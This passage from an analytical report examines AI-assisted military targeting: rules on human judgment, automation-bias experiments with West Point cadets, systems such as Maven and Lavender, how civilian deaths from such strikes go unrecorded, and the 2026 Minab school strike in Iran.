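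Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version of its autonomous weapons policy shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The letter, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes at length, also describes an enemy motive that most discussions of adversaries leave out. If an American weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts US forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them. An enemy could therefore gain by tricking a weapon into hitting a crowd. Gallego offers no example of such an attack, but this motive would make large false engagements more likely than ordinary battlefield deception does.

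Congress has considered writing its own rule. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with people, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A law would be harder to waive or rewrite than a directive, but it would still have to define what counts as exercising that authority. Otherwise, an officer with ten seconds to press a button might satisfy it.

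Other governments use similarly flexible wording. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that the British military requires "appropriate human oversight". A related defence ministry document describes this as meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly supported "meaningful human control" in UN talks on autonomous weapons. On the British reading, the amount of human involvement still varies with the circumstances, even though "control" sounds stricter than "judgment".

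### How often people accept bad advice

Few experiments have tested whether soldiers catch a machine's mistakes. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first studied 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. The samples were representative in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, but included only city residents in China and Russia. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026).

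Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. The first five were easier than the last five, in which the picture could completely hide one of the three features.

After each first answer, most participants received advice and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied three things about the advice: whether it came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether they described the source as extensively tested or still being tested, and whether the advice was right. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

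In the nine-country study, people were especially likely to switch when they heard that their adviser had been extensively tested. Automation bias also varied with how much people knew about AI, in a pattern that the researchers compare to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's quiz questions about AI correctly.

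For a fair comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
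| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful for the forecast. The 3.9% in the second row comes from trials with both right and wrong advice, so it understates how often cadets followed wrong advice. When the researchers counted only wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, cadets followed it about one time in 12 (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%).

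This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers will accept whatever a computer tells them, but weaker evidence that military training made the difference. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

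They also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but the last row of the table probably exaggerates this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. They analysed 516, so the total seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and agreed with the software would then be counted as rejecting its advice, because they didn't switch answers.

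The cadets' response to the descriptions of testing matters more. Across human and AI advisers, they switched in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong in both cases, so a few misleading words nearly doubled the rate of switching. Well-trained officers may trust a poorly tested weapon for the same reason if its paperwork is good.

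### From the experiment to a real strike

The cadets' rate of one in 12 is close to the one in ten that the earlier illustration used for *s*, the chance that nobody stops an error in time, but it does not confirm that estimate. The cadets looked at the aircraft and gave their own answer before they heard any advice. An officer using decision support often sees the recommendation first, and may have no separate view to compare it with.

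The researchers also had to leave out the harder rounds, because nobody could check the advice when the picture hid a feature. Those rounds most resemble a strike on a building, where an officer can see the roof from above and still not know whether soldiers or children are underneath. The experiment therefore measured only how often people accept bad advice they can refute, while *s* also includes errors they can't refute.

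Danzig's doubt about operators who see only the machine's data also applies to a second reviewer. If two officers each miss one error in 12 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about one in 144. If both read the same summary of the same outdated file, the second may miss nearly everything the first missed. An army could easily reduce this overlap by giving the second officer the raw images and hiding the software's recommendation until the officer has written down an answer, much as the experiment did.

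Better software can make human review less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system errs once in 100 recommendations and officers miss a fifth of its errors, so that one recommendation in 500 is an error that gets through. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to one in 1,000 but officers relax and miss four-fifths of the errors, one in 1,250 gets through. Each strike is safer by a factor of two and a half instead of ten. If the army also uses the system five times as often, it will make twice as many mistakes as before.

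### When targets come quickly

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under manual control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is compatible with the West Point results. A cadet who can resist bad advice when given ten seconds and a clear picture may be unable to do so with hundreds of targets to review, each with its own file of intelligence.

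Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes, a task that used to take hours or days.

Suppose a headquarters handles 500 targets in a 12-hour day. With 2,000 staff, it has 48 hours of staff time for each target, compared with 29 minutes if it has 20 staff. If one commander must approve all 500, that commander has 86 seconds for each, with no breaks.

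Some of the lost time would not have helped anyone catch errors. Staff may have spent much of those 48 hours moving data between systems, and software that does this can leave an officer more time to think. The overall speed is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked a given target. Better measures are how many minutes the last reviewer had, what that person could see besides the recommendation, and how often reviewers rejected one. If officers approve 999 recommendations in 1,000, the software may be excellent or the officers may not be properly checking its recommendations, and no one can tell which without checking the targets later.

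Early reports about Lavender, Israeli software that searches records of suspected combatants, described operators with only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much confidence commanders had chosen to require before a strike. That would clear the operators of automation bias, but it would not make the strikes safer. If a commander orders staff to act on every match above a certain score, the number of errors depends on that score, and training the staff to be more sceptical would change little.

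Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures can tell personnel to trust software more than its accuracy justifies. A human judgment rule would prevent most harm in such a case if it governed the procedure as well as the person. It could set a minimum time for each review, require a second source for any building that might hold civilians, and pause strikes when staff fall behind. Directive 3000.09 requires training and procedures suited to each weapon but sets no such minimums.

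### Who sets the limits

Companies that supply the models can impose their own limits. In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon, which wanted its suppliers to accept any lawful use, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger government systems.

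The best case for Anthropic's limit on weapons is about reliability. A developer has seen its model fail in ways that a customer has not, and the law of war sets no maximum error rate, so a lawful use can still be unwise. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons, officials can waive its senior review, and a president can order a rewrite in three months. A contract gives some protection independent of those officials. A company that believes its product is unfit for a purpose can also reasonably decline to sell it for that purpose.

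The government's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, while nobody elects a software company. A supplier cannot see most of the intelligence behind a military decision, and its staff may disagree with a war for political reasons. A company that can change or restrict a model soldiers depend on could weaken them in the middle of a battle. Even someone who wants strict limits on autonomous weapons might prefer Congress to set them, because a company can drop its own limits when it needs the money.

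The courts have split so far. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

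Neither of those grounds concerns whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets. The dispute is better evidence about bargaining power between the government and its suppliers. The Pentagon was willing to punish a major supplier for keeping a restriction. The June memorandum goes further and directs officials to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" against its policy, with waivers of up to a year. Other suppliers now have a strong reason to accept the government's terms, so a company's veto is an unreliable safeguard to assume in a forecast that runs several years ahead.

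Anthropic's restriction was also narrower than the public argument about it might suggest, covering only weapons that choose and attack targets without a person. If Claude helped draw up a target list and an officer approved each entry, the weapon would not be fully autonomous, and neither the company's limit nor the Pentagon's senior review would prevent this.

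## Checking how harm from AI-assisted strikes is recorded

A military AI system could kill 60 people by mistake, despite testing, human review and its supplier's limits, and never be recognized as having caused an AI disaster. Armed forces expect some civilian deaths in any war and could count these among them. The deaths might go unrecorded, or the record might leave out the software's part in them. A later accident involving civilian AI could then become known as the first AI disaster, even though military AI had already caused serious harm.

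### How a mistake becomes an ordinary casualty

The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Both rules depend on what the commander believed at the time. A commander who had good reason to trust software that labelled a clinic as a barracks may have broken no law, so legal reviewers could clear the commander without asking why the software was wrong.

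American casualty records also don't show whether a strike used AI. Congress requires the Pentagon to report each year on the civilians its operations have killed. Few other militaries publish anything similar, according to *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2025 gives the date, place and type (such as "Air") of each operation and the numbers killed and injured, but does not mention AI.

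The Pentagon's internal assessments could fill this gap, because a December 2023 instruction lists finding the causes of civilian harm among their purposes. But Airwars reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that in the hundreds of assessments it has reviewed, the Pentagon had not looked into the technology behind the choice of target. Many of them date from before 2022, when the military used AI less.

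The annual report also covers only weapons that US forces operate. In 2022, an American headquarters used Maven to send Ukraine as many as 267 possible targets in one day, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. If one of those targets had been a crowded shelter and a Ukrainian rocket had hit it, the deaths would not have appeared in any American casualty report.

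A rise in the error rate is hard to spot even when the deaths are on record. Suppose an air force hits the wrong target in 2% of its strikes. It should expect 20 mistakes in 1,000 strikes. If new software adds five more, the total of 25 will not look unusual, because chance alone would produce 25 or more about 15% of the time at the old rate. Someone would have to track the error rate over several campaigns to notice the rise. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) notes that the RAND Corporation found the US military lacked the structures to monitor such trends.

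### Barisha and western Iraq

On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. He lost his right hand, and his two friends died.

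The Pentagon rejected his claim, saying that the men were enemy combatants because the van had kept going after warning shots. NPR, the American public broadcaster, sued for the confidential review. In *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties*, Estrin (2023) used the review's aerial photographs to show that the van had travelled only 50 to 70 feet between the warning shots and the strike, which takes two or three seconds at 15 miles an hour. Larry Lewis, who has advised the military on civilian casualties and read thousands of such cases, thought the crew had misidentified civilians.

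The military held no formal investigation because it had judged the allegations not credible. It later opened a second review but never released the results.

Barisha is a clear example of absorption, but it is doubtful that AI made an error there. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people decided that it was hostile. The van was driving towards American troops, who might soon have noticed it without help, so the deaths might have happened without Maven's output. For more than six years, the official position was that two combatants had died. Nobody outside the military knew that AI was involved until Manson's book revealed Maven's role in 2026, so outsiders could not discuss these questions before then.

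In Iraq, by contrast, the US military disclosed its use of AI before it acknowledged any civilian deaths. On the night of 2–3 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that two civilians had probably died, then in July 2025 confirmed the death of one man, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Newswav's repost of an article from *The Independent*.

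Airwars identified the man as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It thinks this may be the first time any military has acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike. His family received a condolence letter but says it got no money from the US military.

When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had been used at any point. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described. These answers are hard to reconcile, and without better records nobody can apply the counterfactual test.

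Better records might also have shown that the software was not at fault. The strike hit a parked car, and al-Rawi was standing a few metres away. If the car was a valid target, the software may have been right, and his death would have been incidental harm rather than the result of a false engagement.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's study, a joint project of Airwars and The Intercept, compares Airwars' records of many strikes from the two years before Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017 with those from the two years after. Airwars counts deaths reported by local and other sources and gives a minimum and a maximum. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, and the deaths per strike below are calculated from that summary.

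| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in deaths per strike.

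Even the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the fractions in the last row mean 9 of 64 strikes and between 31 and 34 of 153, a gap at least that large would appear roughly 17% to 28% of the time with no change in the underlying rate.

The comparison also can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of other changes. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. Lower-ranking commanders could approve attacks, and the military relied more on private contractors. The looser rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so they also affected the end of the "before" period. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

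Maven may have done very little at first. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found it helpful at times, although more than half its detections were wrong. Some strikes in the "after" column therefore probably had no help from Maven, but information about which ones is classified.

The data also have weaknesses. The study's minimum death counts for the four years total 104, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of only 91 for the whole period since 2007. That page counts only declared or likely US actions, so the study probably includes attacks that are harder to attribute. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries operate in Somalia and that Airwars may sometimes attribute their strikes to the United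 States.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Nobody outside the Pentagon can do this without its records. The existing study is therefore weak evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous. It is better evidence against confident claims that Maven made them safer, since Palantir praised the software's role in protecting civilians when asked about the findings, but gave no figures in the reply Bot Mutiny quotes.

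Lives that AI saved could also go unrecorded, because a strike that software prevents leaves no casualties to count. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later argued, perhaps rightly, that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli system Lavender worked on a much larger scale. In *Lavender*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used the system to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants, with as many as 37,000 on its list at one point. The software gave almost everyone there a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants.

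According to Ynetnews, intelligence officers said the army approved wide use of Lavender after their unit checked a random sample and found it 90% accurate. In a passage excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Fortune (2024) notes that the sources were all anonymous and that it could not verify their accounts. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of hurried approvals were probably wrong.

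The Israeli military rejects this description. In a statement that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes, it said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers could attack. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the military also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. In its response to *The Guardian*, the military said that it directs strikes only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality.

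Both accounts describe software that combines intelligence about suspected militants, but they disagree about what officers did with the results. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations, which makes errors more likely but doesn't establish how many people died as a result.

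If the figures are right and 90% is the share of marked people who were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could approve the entire list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the list is not a death toll. The error rate also leaves out people near a target, so even a perfectly accurate list could lead to strikes that killed whole families if commanders accepted those deaths in advance.

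### Many small errors or one disaster

Of these cases, only Lavender might already have passed the threshold of 50 deaths. If it wrongly marked 3,700 people, only one in 74 of them would need to have died in strikes that human analysts would not have proposed. Each such strike could be a false engagement, because a commander who accepts a 10% error rate may still not want to kill a particular innocent man.

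But to count as a single disaster, the deaths would also have to form a closely linked chain, for example because one faulty rule had marked hundreds of people. Thousands of deaths from unrelated mistakes would be terrible but would not qualify. No public record shows which wrongly marked people died or why the software marked them, so a serious AI disaster may have happened in Gaza without anyone being able to confirm it.

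The 79 deaths in Somalia are easier to classify. Even if Maven had caused all of them, they were spread over more than 30 strikes that killed or injured civilians, and nobody has traced them to a common flaw.

A count of incidents can hide how much harm each one involved. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, files The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) under one incident that covers two Israeli systems, Lavender and the Gospel. That incident could include anything from a few mistaken strikes to thousands, but a count would give it the same weight as a single fatal car crash.

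The forecast depends most on how often militaries hide large losses of life, and the absorption objection is weaker on that question. In early 2020, US Africa Command admitted to two civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139 since 2007, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). The official count was at most 3% of Airwars' estimate.

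In Yemen in 2025, where a few strikes caused most of the known deaths, the official count was much closer to Airwars's. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in three incidents, while Airwars documented at least 224 in at least 30. The official report covered a tenth of the incidents but about two-thirds of the deaths. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents, so those shares may rise.

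Two of those strikes killed more than 50 civilians each. The Pentagon acknowledged 80 deaths at Ras Isa port and 68 at a migrant detention centre in Saada, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). A table in the official report lists 68 people killed and 47 injured at Saada, which is consistent with the report's totals. The text below the table reverses the two figures, which would put the strike under the 50-death threshold.

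Neither entry gives a cause. If software had recommended striking the detention centre, readers of the report could learn how many people died without learning that the strike was an AI disaster. There is no public evidence that software did so, and many ordinary intelligence failures could produce the same entry.

The military can also leave much of a death toll unresolved by not deciding whether the dead were civilians or fighters. Its investigation of a 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, concluded that the strike had killed at least four civilians and 16 fighters. Investigators could not determine the status of more than 60 others, according to *US says Syria airstrike investigated by NYT 'legitimate'*. The article describes no role for AI, but an AI error could lead to the same uncertainty.

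The share of military AI disasters that people would recognise is *d* × *a*, where *d* is the chance that outsiders establish a toll of at least 50 and *a* is the chance that they then establish AI as a necessary cause. If *d* were 80% and *a* only 10%, people would recognise 8% of these disasters. Raising *d* to 100% would increase the share to only 10%, whereas raising *a* to 50% would increase it to 40%. The cases before 2026 suggest that *a* is the lower of the two for large strikes, but there are too few cases to estimate it reliably.

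### When armed forces did investigate

Some military accidents have led to thorough inquiries. The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 was investigated within weeks, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million in compensation for the victims. Patriot crews changed their procedures within days of shooting down a British Tornado. Unlike the men in the van at Barisha, the airline passengers and allied aircrew killed in these accidents could not be passed off as enemy fighters.

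An inquiry doesn't always settle what part a machine played. Lawfare blames the 1988 shootdown mainly on automation bias and says the Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, but the official investigation attributed the wrong label to the crew. Writers still disagree about this case even though 290 people died and the investigation was published, and they will find it harder to agree about classified targeting software.

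Outside pressure has also made the Pentagon better at admitting civilian deaths. After such pressure, it accepted that 105 civilians died in a 2017 strike that collapsed a building in Mosul, Iraq. The 2023 instruction requires commands to set up cells that assess civilian harm, using people who had no direct part in the strike.

The US military can now reopen old cases, as it did with an April 2018 strike near El Buur, Somalia, that killed a woman and child. According to The Intercept (2023), an inquiry acknowledged both deaths but found that the crew had followed standard procedures. In 2025, Africa Command reassessed the strike using new ways of examining the footage and accepted that it had also killed a teenage boy. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* reported that the family of the woman and child was still waiting for an apology and compensation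 when a reporter met them in 2023. The Pentagon also decided not to make payments for any of the three Yemen incidents.

Progress has since partly reversed. The Trump administration tried to close the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, though that would require Congress to change the law, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. There is now less official information about the at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia than there would have been two years earlier. By comparison, driverless-car programmes have been halted after single deaths.

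Public pressure can make up for some of this when a strike is large enough, as the reaction to Minab did in 2026. Identifying the software's role still depends on what the military records. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Maven, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If the military kept that notice in each strike's file, along with the software's recommendation and the evidence the officer saw, an investigator could at least start to work out whether the strike would have happened without AI.

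## Working through the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least one US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. About 157 people died, most of them children. The death toll was about three times the threshold for a serious AI disaster. Most accounts agree that American planners relied on an old record listing the school as part of a naval base. They differ on how much the Maven Smart System contributed, and the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

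### How the school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of a base used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *When Intelligence Fails*, published by Just Security, reports that between 2013 and 2016 workers fenced the building off from the base, removed its watchtowers and gave it three entrances for the public. They also painted its walls pink and blue and marked out a pitch for games on the tarmac. ProPublica reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. The base, which was a lawful target, stayed in use a few yards away.

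An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the military's official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record.

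Old satellite pictures only partly explain the mistake. The *New York Times*, also cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and the public entrances were there by then, so a careful look at even those pictures could have revealed the mistake.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, still labelled the building as part of the base when it supplied target data for the war. Officers at Central Command reportedly turned that data into coordinates without checking it against recent images. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the same label would have missed the error.

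Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's target-development platform. If this is right, the software correctly flagged a problem and people overrode it. But a warning that a record is old is much weaker than one that a building is a school. If hundreds of records carried the same alert, officers could easily have stopped paying attention to it.

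Target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that checks the intelligence behind a target, could have been one more chance to catch the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that no commander would skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. It remains unclear whether Central Command used it for Minab.

### The pace of the campaign and the cuts to staff

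The Decoder reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. That is about one every 86 seconds. US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Airwars found that more sites were attacked in the opening days than at the start of any recent American or Israeli campaign, including the one in Gaza.

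That pace doesn't show how long anyone had to check the school. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes the Minab compound as a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance from satellite images and other intelligence. It had probably been on a list Central Command had built up over decades. Reviewers would normally have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The campaign's speed could have shortened that last review, but the wrong label had already gone uncorrected for years without that time pressure.

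The Pentagon had also lost most of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes. About 200 staff once worked on reducing civilian harm, and former personnel told ProPublica that around 90% of that effort was gone by the time of the strike. Central Command cut its team of ten to one person, then refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. Former staff said that under the old plan, the teams would have started months before the war, mapping where civilians lived and worked and updating the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites.

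Wes Bryant, who led the assessment of civilian harm at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, says that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating no-strike lists. He lost his job in those cuts and has since become a prominent critic of the administration, but his claim is plausible, because such updates are meant to catch cases like a school next to a naval base. The cuts removed a good chance of finding the error, but they did not create it. Bryant also says that the list was already well known to be out of date, and the 2019 note had sat unread while the centre was at full strength.

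### The strike and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, a school day in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press investigation, describes what happened next. Teachers in Minab decided to send the children home and called their parents. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was coming. Ten minutes later he heard explosions.

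The attack damaged at least five buildings in the compound. Just Security reports that three missiles struck in quick succession, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils after the first. The Associated Press could not verify how many missiles hit the school. The number matters for judging whether anyone could have called off the later missiles, but it does not affect the forecast, because they would all count as one event.

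Counts of the dead differ by up to about 25 people. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the lowest count, which came from the local prosecutor. Farida Shaheed, the United Nations special rapporteur on education, gave one of the highest.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to the Associated Press | 168 |
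| UN special rapporteur on education | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, according to The New Arab | 182 (168 children and 14 teachers) |

The last figure probably comes from a misreading, since 168 was the state media's total for all victims. Airwars has the best evidence for its minimum because it spent months identifying 157 victims, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Doctors had counted at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day, an undercount that was still more than twice the threshold.

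### What the accounts say about AI

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed human error. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. On this account, AI would probably have helped, because an internet search or a closer comparison of old and new images could have revealed the school.

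Six months later, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told it that the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises those findings, though its headline goes further than they do. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

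| | Albergotti, March 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review |
| Main failures | Analysts missed changes in images and public information | Flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI |
| Where the target came from | A list that people had built over many years | A recommendation by Maven |

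Bloomberg's account deserves more weight because its sources had worked on the review and had six more months of evidence. The two accounts also conflict less than their headlines suggest. People may have put the compound on the target list years earlier, and Maven may have selected it from that list and recommended hitting it on the first day. In that case, "recommended" would mean that the software ranked an existing target, not that it mistook a school for a base.

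Just Security had raised this possibility before Bloomberg's report. Officials had said an AI tool was unlikely to have caused the error, but Just Security warned that if Maven took in the old label without checking it, the system could have passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who would have questioned a ten-year-old database entry might have trusted it on a modern screen, next to a suggested missile and a priority score.

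Maven did more than suggest targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that it combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to attack and proposed routes and munitions, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. These functions could speed up a strike on the wrong building even if the software did not choose that building.

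Nobody has reported that Maven launched the missile by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was giving an outsider's opinion, but American procedure makes it very likely that he was right. Whoever approved the strike may still have seen only the wrong label.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and has since added checks for inconsistent intelligence. By November, the company had a new focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

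Using more AI can make sense even after a strike that some officials blamed partly on AI. Software that compared each target with public maps would have had a source independent of MIDB, the official database, and those maps had shown a school for more than a decade. Software that only reread MIDB would have found nothing wrong. If officers come to rely on the new checks and they miss another school, the software's role in the deaths will be harder to dispute.

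### The embassy in Belgrade

American planners had made a similar mistake long before Maven. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement agency nearby. CIA director George Tenet later told Congress that officers had estimated the agency's position from its street address, using a method unsuited to precise targeting. An outdated map also contributed to the mistake, as Just Security notes. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the databases meant to protect such buildings did not show its new location. An intelligence officer questioned the target beforehand, but the attack went ahead.

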